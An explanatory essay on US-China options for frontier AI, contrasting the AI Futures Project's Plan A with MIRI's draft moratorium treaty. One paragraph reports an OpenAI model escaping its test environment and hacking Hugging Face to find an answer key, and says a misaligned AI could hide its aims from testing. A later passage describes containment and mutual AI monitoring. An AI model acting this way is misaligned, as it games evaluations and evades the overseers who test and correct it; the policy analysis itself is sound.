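# Frontier AI development under an international deal or a global moratorium: the trade-offs and the risk of covert projects

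## The choice between a regulated deal and a moratorium

Most development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, takes place in the United States and China. Many of the companies say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Suppose both governments came to fear the outcome of the race to build it. Each would want the other to slow down but would not trust its promises, and neither would gain much by stopping alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The two governments would therefore need an agreement, and they would have to decide what it allowed.

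The two governments could agree to a regulated deal, which would let frontier development continue within limits that they jointly verify and can raise over time. Or they could agree to a moratorium, which would halt frontier development everywhere until stated conditions are met. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a detailed scenario for a deal, called Plan A, in July 2026. In the scenario, action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group's *AI 2040*, which announced Plan A, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty for a moratorium. Neither proposal is close to adoption.

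The governments would be afraid of five dangers that Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, named in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In rising order of his concern, they are misuse by small groups (especially to make biological weapons), the loss of nearly all jobs, a third world war, the concentration of power in a few hands, and the loss of human control over AI. He ties these dangers to a race, and a treaty about computer chips might help.

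### Compute, software progress and the intelligence explosion

Developers can make AI more capable by using more compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. An Nvidia H100, the usual reference chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. One H100 would need more than a century to train the model, while 10,000 at perfect efficiency would need about five days. Training on this scale takes thousands of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and outsiders can look for both.

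Developers can also get more capability from the same compute by improving algorithms, data and training methods. By the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, this software progress has cut the number of operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that rate continued, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years. Some of the progress comes in jumps, such as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, which alone cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. An agreement that controls only chips therefore gets weaker every year, and it may weaken suddenly.

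An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. The idea goes back to I. J. Good. As Smith (2026) puts it in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the smarter AI gets, the faster it can make itself smarter. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who doubts that such an explosion is close, described the mechanism in a conversation with Kokotajlo that appears in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. With a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed data, better AIs use the chips more efficiently for AI research, which in turn produces better AIs. If this loop runs long enough before it fizzles out, a company might get something like ten years of progress in six months without building a new data centre. Much of the disagreement is about whether each round of improvement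 makes up for the growing difficulty of finding the next one, which determines whether the loop runs that long.

Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. Kokotajlo's example is an OpenAI model that used unreported software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face, to look for the answer key. Engineers cannot fix such behavior by correcting a line of code, because it comes from the hundreds of billions of numbers or more that training sets. No one can say with certainty how the resulting system will act in situations unlike those in its training. Kokotajlo adds that testing may miss the worst cases, since a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could conceal its aims until it no longer had to.

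Finally, a decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to overpower all the others. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives an example in which AI makes the American economy grow by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%. If the two start out equal, the ratio between them grows by a quarter each year, and after ten years the American economy is nine times as large. An intelligence explosion could open a gap much sooner. Kokotajlo worries that a six-month lead, which means little at an ordinary pace of research, could become an enormous difference in capability once AI does the research. A government that believes this has a reason to race even if it thinks the race is dangerous.

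### Finding the chips

Under either a regulated deal or a moratorium, the parties first have to find existing AI chips, move them to sites that inspectors monitor, and track new production so that later chips go to such sites too. A government cannot know whether its rival is keeping to a limit, high or low, unless it knows where the rival's chips are.

New chips are easier to track than existing ones because only a few companies design them and only a few can make them. The designers include Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and the manufacturers include TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Inspectors at the factories could check that chips go only to licensed buyers.

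Existing chips are easier to find because most of them sit in very large buildings. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that big companies' large data centres hold something like 99% of the compute that would be useful for AI progress. To find the rest, investigators would follow the manufacturers' sales records, look for unexplained power consumption, demand inspections of suspicious sites and rely on whistleblowers. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project expects such a search to find 98.5% of existing chips.

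That figure comes from Plan A itself, and the evidence on smuggling is a reason to treat it with some care. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents (units of computing power equal to one H100) smuggled into China through 2025, or about a third of the country's total compute. The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Inspectors would not necessarily miss a smuggled chip, since a buyer may have installed it in an ordinary commercial data centre. Still, if analysts can't estimate past smuggling to within a factor of five, each government will find it hard to accept the other's inventory without proof.

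Scher and colleagues argue that old chips still matter even if new and better ones will soon outnumber them. The danger depends on whether there are enough unmonitored chips to train a dangerous system, not on their share of the world's stock. They also reject a system of voluntary declarations, because China and the United States would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They wouldn't rely on security features in the chips themselves either, at least for now, because the owner of a chip in an unknown location could decline to update its firmware.

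Once the chips are in known places, inspectors and monitoring devices have to establish what the chips are doing. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Alexander thinks the technology would take a year or two to get ready. The expense looks small compared with the political difficulty. A government that has let its rival's inspectors into its most valuable data centres has already done one of the hardest things that either agreement would require.

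The two arrangements differ only from this point on. Under a regulated deal, companies keep training frontier models at the monitored sites, up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. Under a moratorium, the same chips may run existing models but not train more capable ones. A moratorium also has to restrict research into algorithms, because better software would otherwise let people do more and more with the computing power they were still allowed.

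### Covert projects and overt breakouts

A party could break either agreement in secret or in the open. A covert project is an AI development effort hidden from the other parties. In one scenario from the AI Futures Project, the Chinese Communist Party builds a data centre under a hydroelectric power station and fills it with smuggled chips. A project like that can continue until someone finds it, but it has very little compute.

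In an overt breakout, a party uses its declared chips to race ahead, and the others learn of it at once or soon afterwards. Unlike a covert project, the breakout can use almost all of the party's compute, but it has very little time before rivals respond. The party may not have planned the breach from the start. Kokotajlo mentions that an unrelated conflict, such as a war over Taiwan, could end cooperation and set both sides racing.

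Finding hidden chips does not stop a breakout. Scher and colleagues say this about their own treaty, which relies on diplomatic pressure and sanctions and, if those fail, on other means of disrupting the offending project. They also concede that the breakout time (the interval between the breach and a dangerous result) might be short as long as AI chips exist. If the parties had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Infrequent inspections also give violators time. If auditors come once a month, a company that begins a forbidden training run as they leave has a month before the next inspection.

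So an agreement could account for every last hidden chip and still fail within weeks, and an agreement with a fearsome deterrent against open breaches could lose to a cluster that nobody knew about. The two arrangements have to be judged against each kind of breach separately. Several considerations then bear on the choice:

- A covert project may be more dangerous or less dangerous depending on whether the monitored projects are advancing or standing still.
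- Either agreement may collapse, and what follows will depend on the chips and algorithms that the parties have by then.
- Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, needs time but may also need more capable AI systems to study and to work with.
- Each arrangement puts power over AI into the hands of particular governments, companies and inspectors, who might abuse it.
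- Each arrangement changes the likelihood of war, since a government that fears a rival's breakout may decide to attack the rival's data centres.

### The dispute over near-term superintelligence

The case for either agreement assumes that superintelligence may arrive within years, and many well-informed people don't accept this. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks the assumption into three claims: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, and so speed up its own progress; that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans; and that those systems will transform the world very shortly after they arrive. Each claim predicts both a direction of change and its speed, and a person can accept the direction while rejecting the speed.

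The sceptics reject different claims. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues against an imminent explosion. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain their broader disagreement in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. The AI Futures Project's reply to them, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes several theses, including that advanced AI will be slow to spread through the economy once it exists, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible. The writer Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, sees an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who, like him, do not.

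Some forecasts changed considerably during 2026. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls thinking earlier that year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Such dates are hard to compare directly because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, one forecaster may be dating the automation of AI research, another the automation of all white-collar work, and a third the moment after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

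Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near has little reason to want either arrangement, because the drawbacks exist whether or not it is. Scher and colleagues list forgone benefits from AI, the loss of the American lead, secrets that may leak through inspection, and losses to industry and investors. Mowshowitz, who thinks superintelligence probably is coming soon, says that those who disagree should oppose Plan A "or anything like Plan A" and should say so plainly. Alexander also concedes that if the world is merely on track for a few clever AI products in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and "none of this really matters".

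The choice is less simple for the many people somewhere in between. In Patel's debate of late November 2026, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt, but Erdil's 20% is the chance of an intelligence explosion, not extinction, and he thinks it is too early to pause. He and Kokotajlo still agreed that the world needs a plan. A government that shared Erdil's forecast might reasonably want to start locating chips now, because there will be more of them to find later, and postpone any decision about limiting their use.

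## What a deal that permits frontier development would contain

A regulated deal lets frontier development continue under shared, verified limits that can rise. The limits must bind more than one country, so a national law does not qualify, however strict it is. Each side also needs some way to see what the other side's chips are doing, so a pair of matching promises is not enough. Companies must be free to train new frontier models up to the current limit, and the parties need a way to decide when to raise it.

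The fullest example is Plan A, a story by the AI Futures Project that runs from 2027 to 2040, with supplements on the details. In an interview for Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo, one of its six authors, said the purpose of a delay is to give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it raises. Most of the plan is about what governments and companies would do with that time.

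### From the first declarations to audited data centres

In the story, the American president proposes a deal in 2029 and China accepts. The two governments begin by restricting new chips to licensed buyers. Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that similar restrictions already exist. The deal would tighten them and let both countries take part in the auditing.

The next component is a census of existing chips. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes the first stage of this census as crude but easy to verify. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, publicly declare their purchases, and their suppliers declare their sales. Analysts from many countries review the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. Within a year, the census covers every company that holds more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800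 H100-equivalents.

Investigators can't trace about 1% of the compute sold, mostly because smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. They later find half of it in data centres that they spot on satellite images. For the rest, both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. (The plan's own text is a little more optimistic than Alexander's 98.5%: each government ends the year confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1%.)

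During the census, companies may run existing models but may not train new ones. Each country fits the other's data centres with devices that can verify compliance. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the halt on training lasts about six months, until the monitoring equipment is in place.

The chips then go to two types of licensed data centre. Training centres, where companies run experiments and build new models, publish logs of their activity. Inference centres run finished models for customers, whose queries stay private. This split lets governments restrict research without cutting off businesses that depend on AI. By the end of 2029, most of the world has joined the deal, and the members call themselves the Consortium.

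### A ceiling that both countries raise

Under the deal, research would resume in 2030. Existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, would train the new models, but none would be allowed to exceed a capability ceiling. The United States and China would raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people everywhere would get access to the resulting AIs.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies. Many readers assumed that a global regulator would set the ceiling, and Kokotajlo says this misconception frustrates him most. A company has to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to train or release. Its own government decides whether to accept it. Other governments can see the same evidence and can complain, bargain or threaten if they think the decision was wrong.

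Alexander gives several reasons not to wait too long before raising the ceiling. He expects any such agreement to collapse eventually, and he points out that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Anyone with hidden chips gets more out of them the longer the deal runs. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and once a university laboratory has enough hardware to train a dangerous AI, inspectors can't watch everyone who might do it. Delay also leaves the world exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. He thinks these considerations allow a delay of a decade or a few decades, but not centuries.

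### More chips and fewer discoveries

In the story, the Consortium tries to get most of its progress from larger training runs and to hold back progress in algorithms. The census threshold implies a world hardware stock of about 280 million H100-equivalents, and by 2034 the stock has reached 60 billion, a little over 200 times as much.

People who want to slow AI down make this choice because governments can reverse a build-up of computing power by switching off or destroying data centres, but they can't make people forget an algorithm.

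The choice between adding compute and improving algorithms also affects anyone who is cheating. Suppose the Consortium wants its largest training run to be 100 times as effective as it is now. If it uses 100 times as much compute with the same algorithms, a hidden cluster gains nothing, because its owner has no new chips or methods. If it instead keeps the same chips and finds algorithms that are 100 times as efficient, its best model will be just as capable, but the hidden cluster will also become 100 times as effective once its owner learns the algorithms.

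The drawback of Plan A is that the world accumulates a great many chips. Kokotajlo says that if the agreement broke down, the parties might race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without it. The plan therefore includes mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country can destroy or disable the other's chips if the deal fails.

### Why the research has to be public

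Plan A would require companies to publish nearly everything about how they build frontier models, including the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques. This is close to the opposite of current practice. Companies would still keep the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, inside guarded data centres.

Kokotajlo has several reasons for wanting this. Alignment research would go faster if scientists outside the companies could study the best models. Competitors and independent experts could warn people when a company took a dangerous shortcut. Companies and governments would find it much harder to train AIs with secret loyalties, since anyone could inspect the training records. Publication would also let other companies catch up, and he thinks it dangerous for only a few people to control the best AIs. The rule would also help slow software progress, because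 a company that can't keep a discovery to itself has less reason to spend money looking for one.

Kokotajlo's co-authors were less sure. Some thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough, but he does not trust ordinary auditors. He also thinks this is probably the element of the plan least likely to happen.

Publishing research could help the wrong people. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader argued that AI has always advanced because researchers shared their ideas freely. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI and Anthropic built on it. If someone now published a method for training a superhuman AI on modest hardware, people could use it outside the big data centres where inspectors would be watching. The reader would restrict advanced research to people with security clearances and keep Chinese officials constantly present in American laboratories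 and American officials in Chinese ones.

A member of the team replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases, but the team was open to the idea if the political will appeared and someone found a way to limit the harm. Another participant pointed out that, under the reader's alternative, if officials from both countries saw the discovery of an extremely efficient algorithm, both governments could run it in secret. Secrecy would keep the algorithm from everyone else, but these two governments are the best able to build a covert project.

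How much publication helps a small hidden project depends on how often important discoveries work without a large cluster. One participant estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but offered no evidence. If that estimate is roughly right, publication helps such a project less than one might fear, although the remaining 10% could still include a decisive discovery.

### The pause in 2035 and the handover in 2040

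In the mid-2030s the ceiling reaches its final level, top-expert AI, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Alexander explains that the ceiling stops there because such AIs are similar enough to present ones that present alignment techniques might mostly work on them, and because people could still confine them if the techniques failed. The data centres would have network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search everyone who left. AIs from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Alexander concedes that these measures would not contain a superintelligence.

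The Consortium then sets billions of these AIs to work on alignment. In the story they succeed by about 2040, and governments begin to hand over control. In Alexander's version, aligned AIs take the final say over things like nuclear weapons, while people continue to run day-to-day policy. In Hamamoto's version, people could no longer shut the AIs down if they wanted to, so a plan that insists on reversible progress for ten years ends with an irreversible handover.

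The date matters less than the title *AI 2040* suggests. Alexander says that the story puts an intelligence explosion soon after the handover only for narrative reasons, and that if the AIs ask for time until 2100, they should get it. Kokotajlo's team would let the pause continue indefinitely if no one solved alignment.

### What the authors recommend and what they imagine

Plan A is written as a story, and readers have had trouble telling its proposals from its plot. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Richard Ngo, who helped critique the drafts, complained of this. Kokotajlo says that the key recommendations are what the plan proposes, and everything else is a prediction of what would follow. The recommendations include a verified slowdown, public research, the spread of AI across many companies and countries, and the ability to reverse the growth in compute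 if the deal fails.

Alexander says that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. He is therefore assuming that the United States acts wisely but predicting that China would accept the deal, and either could prove wrong without the other.

The economic figures are also predictions. In 2032 the American economy grows by about 50%, and the government pays every adult a share of the proceeds. In Alexander's July 2026 post, this dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Hamamoto, who read the text in October, found $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. A reader can doubt all four dividend figures and still support counting chips. The authors predict that foreigners will get a much smaller dividend than Americans, but they don't want this outcome, and Kokotajlo would like the payments to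 be equal in the long run.

Ryan Greenblatt, who also co-wrote the plan, thinks a partial or clumsy version would still be worth having, because verification and very strong transparency are the core of it. That seems right for the early years, when knowing what a rival is doing removes one reason to race. It is less convincing for the 2030s, when the outcome depends on regulators who must judge safety cases for systems nobody has built yet. Kokotajlo thinks that once the plan is in force, it would most likely fail because regulators approve a dangerous AI they wrongly believe is safe.

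He also now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same, because China would take the request more seriously and the benefits would start at once. His median date for when AI research will be fully automated is the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins.

### The lighter proposals of 2026

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's team published four tentative options for domestic regulation, which Hamamoto summarises. One is a temporary pause on improving frontier models. Another would require companies to devote perhaps 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to transparent safety work, leaving 5% for everything else. A third would forbid companies to automate AI research with any model that finished training less than nine months earlier, and the fourth would set a maximum level of risk for third-party assessors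 to enforce. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September, Kokotajlo cited estimates that the leading companies use about half their compute for AI research and suggested cutting that share to about 10%.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined similar legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would limit an intelligence explosion to four to six such steps a year, even if the research took no time. Amodei opposes a general pause. He proposes a domestic law, which would leave Chinese companies free to go faster.

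In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would need such tools before they could verify compliance with a ceiling, and they would still have to agree on where to set it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something closer to a moving ceiling. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, November 2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would be an agreement among companies, not a domestic law or a treaty between governments.

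They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A model that always gave the right continuation a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

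Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks, which can make it much better at those tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company at the perplexity limit could therefore keep building more capable models without breaking the rule.

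The United States and China would face the same difficulty. Inspectors can count chips but have no comparable unit for measuring capability. Plan A deals with this by having regulators judge each safety case on its merits, so two governments may disagree about the same evidence.

### Who decides what is allowed

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, 1a3orn argues that the AI Futures Project's Plan A contains only half of a deal, because the plan has a lot of detail about how governments would monitor compute and threaten to destroy it, but almost none about how they would settle a dispute over its use.

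1a3orn's main example is a dispute in the story over continual learning, which would let an AI pick up new skills on the job from fairly little data. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results with it. The economic value could be huge, but regulators approve a model by studying it before release, and that approval would mean little if the model could later learn things nobody had tested. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable, while American regulators want a ban. The American president and Xi Jinping take up the dispute, bargaining and threatening each other until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too. Over time the Consortium bans whatever practices most nations consider unsafe, with each nation's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

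1a3orn sees this as brute force with better information. Agreements normally narrow the range of things that countries fight about. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, exists so that the stronger party does not simply get its way. A government would hesitate to let its rival destroy its most valuable industry without knowing what steps would come first. There is also little reason to expect a contest of bargaining power to produce wise decisions. 1a3orn suspects that the deal lacks a procedure because any that suited the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa.

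A member of the team behind the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still preferred its answer, but would welcome proposals for a better procedure. Even without one, the team member argued, public research and mutual deterrence would be a significant improvement on the present situation. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he hopes the arguments will grow into a more formal process, with technical experts making the judgement calls. 1a3orn answered that the missing structure is an obstacle to adoption, because the danger a government faces from AI without the deal is diffuse and uncertain, while the deal would expose it to a definite danger from its rival.

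The reply is persuasive about a deal that both countries have already signed, but it doesn't explain why they would sign. It might help to forbid any disputed practice by default until both the United States and China accept it. Neither country could then outvote the other, and the rule would settle the continual-learning dispute on the day it began. The rule also fits a ceiling that the two countries are already supposed to raise together. But it would give each country a veto over the other's most valuable industry, which it could use for commercial reasons while citing safety.

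### A ceiling that never rises

With two vetoes, the ceiling might stay where it is for decades because the governments can't agree to move it. It is unclear whether they would still have a regulated deal. The definition requires only that the limit be able to rise, so a long delay wouldn't by itself make the deal a moratorium. But the definition also requires frontier development to continue, which a ceiling set at the level of the best existing model might seem to rule out.

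Whether a deal with a capability ceiling permits frontier development depends on what companies may do below the ceiling. If they can still train new frontier models that are safer, cheaper or different in design, and governments keep reviewing the limit, development continues even though capability does not increase. An agreement that bars everyone from training frontier models is a moratorium, regardless of what it is called.

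By this test, Plan A contains a short moratorium, the six months in 2029 when all new training stops. The pause at top-expert AI is less clear-cut, but it still counts as a regulated deal because companies and their AIs continue frontier research and look for designs they can understand better. It resembles a moratorium in that capability stays fixed until researchers solve alignment. When capability is capped but research continues, people keep learning how to build the systems the cap forbids, so each year a party that decided to break the agreement would have more knowledge to draw on.

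## What a global moratorium would contain

Anyone drafting a moratorium has to decide whether to stop large training runs, algorithmic research, chip production, or some combination. They also have to choose the level of capability at which development stops and the conditions for resuming it.

The most detailed draft is the treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in November 2025. It would stop large training runs and restrict the research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Factories could keep making AI chips, but the treaty would restrict research into better ones. It would permit AI slightly below the level of the best models of August 2025, and it has no end date. Many of its fifteen articles adapt provisions from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons.

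### Limits on training

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what an AI can do than how much computing goes into it. But nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training it, so they count arithmetic operations instead:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal.
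- For models that existed before the treaty, further training is illegal above 10²³.

The last rule limits changes to existing models because, by mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and many of these are free to download. Governments can't stop people from running their copies, but they might be able to stop people from making major changes to them.

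The main limit would forbid training runs of a size that was already common. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so its developer could not lawfully train it again. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit low to leave a margin of safety as algorithms improve. As a precedent, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

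That room shrinks while governments wait. If software progress cuts the necessary operations by a factor of three each year, then a year after the draft a run of 10²⁴ operations could produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3. To hold capability at today's level, the parties would have to agree repeatedly to lower the limit, which the treaty allows.

A developer in the middle band must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the operations it will use. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be physically present, and each must approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the inspectors' organisation can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. That organisation can also make exceptions for activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety evaluations, some of which may exceed the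 main limit.

### Sixteen chips

Owners would have to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold to fit the training limits. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit precision. At 8-bit precision, 16 chips kept busy half the time would perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, reaching 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore do a little unapproved training, but forbidden training would be impractically slow.

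The limit on further training of existing models is a tenth of the limit on training new ones, so 16 chips would reach it in about 73 days. Someone could therefore improve a powerful downloaded model beyond the legal limit in a few months without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

After a year, Plan A's census covers companies with as few as about 2,800 H100-equivalents. The MIRI treaty requires governments to find clusters as small as about 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty, expect inspectors to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and those with 10,000 fairly easily, but they are unsure about 1,000 and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

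Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but under inspection. The owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

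Inspectors would supervise chip factories in a similar way, following the chips from fabrication to installation. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The governing body could also cap annual production so that no country could stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

### The ban on research

The treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, or that allows training across many scattered sites. Officials would classify this research as either controlled or banned. They would monitor controlled research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

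The ban on research would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s. People could own a cluster twice that size without declaring it, and Scher knows of no way to find all such clusters.

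A small cluster is less useful for finding out which ideas matter, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of several of the most important advances vary with scale. A researcher who wanted to confirm a promising idea would need more chips, which would make them easier to catch.

The other way to enforce the ban is to monitor people. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. His 28 possible methods include interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, software that checks companies' code, and auditors who work full-time inside AI companies. (US regulators have kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.) He guesses that criminal penalties and the loss of investment would cut frontier research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level. If progress fell in proportion, a ten-year moratorium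 would bring at most about one ordinary year of software progress. But the estimate is informal, and progress may not fall in proportion to effort.

It also depends on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. An AI researcher can be copied in moments and is easier to hide than a human. But governments could monitor AIs closely without raising the same civil liberties objections.

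In the United States, a ban on publishing training methods would also have to withstand free speech challenges in court. Scher and colleagues point to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produced it. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. In a later case, a federal court in California sided with Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wanted to publish his encryption source code, and treated the code as protected speech.

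### Existing AI services

Companies could keep running existing AI systems, such as current versions of ChatGPT, because Scher and colleagues judged that the systems of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Inspectors would mainly have to distinguish running a model from training one. With present algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips, so inspectors could require cables that are fast enough to run a model but too slow to train one. If they couldn't tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to turn the chips off.

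*The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI treaty, keeps this permission for existing AIs but explains why it might not last. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous AI before the moratorium began, inspectors would also have to control how people ran it. They could look for forbidden uses, including weapons design and AI research, or check that chips ran only approved models. They would have to monitor any small cluster that could run the dangerous model.

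Since AI research is one of those forbidden uses, the permission may expire sooner than the catastrophic cases suggest. A government that signed the treaty after AIs had taken over most AI research would have to monitor what customers asked existing services to do.

### Two governments with a veto

The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. It would act only by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

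Unlike Plan A, the treaty bans new training techniques in the middle band by default until the technical body adds them to the approved list. Either government can block an addition.

A government that suspects a hidden site can ask for a challenge inspection, and the host must grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country must also approve the inspectors. Each of the two governments would run an independent verification effort with its own intelligence agencies, which could keep investigating after a veto, but without access to the site.

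Countries that stayed out could not buy AI chips or chipmaking equipment from members. They could still rent monitored chips over the internet, although members might withdraw that access too. Scher and colleagues hope that access to chips would persuade most countries to join. Members could use sanctions, and force as a last resort, against any country that tried to build superintelligence. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

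Under the MIRI rule, a member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before leaving. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends only four months' notice, because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. Members could then leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. The MIRI rule would instead protect everyone else from the country that leaves, but the United States and China seem unlikely to give up their advanced chipmaking equipment in order to withdraw.

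### Stricter and looser versions

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes a shutdown called Plan S as an alternative to its Plan A. Under Plan S, frontier research stops worldwide by 2030. Existing AIs keep running, and American and Chinese auditors work inside each other's projects. Research into better algorithms becomes as taboo for computer scientists as human cloning is for biologists, and progress slows at least tenfold. The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to Plan S but expects the agreement to break down eventually, and it suspects that governments would have to restart development under something like Plan A.

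Plan S leaves the chips in place. Some readers of *AI 2040* asked why governments with so much political will wouldn't dismantle the industry that makes them. One proposed destroying a large share of existing AI chips, along with the most advanced chip factories and the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. The reader also proposed destroying the equipment used to build them and dispersing the engineers so that the knowledge would be lost.

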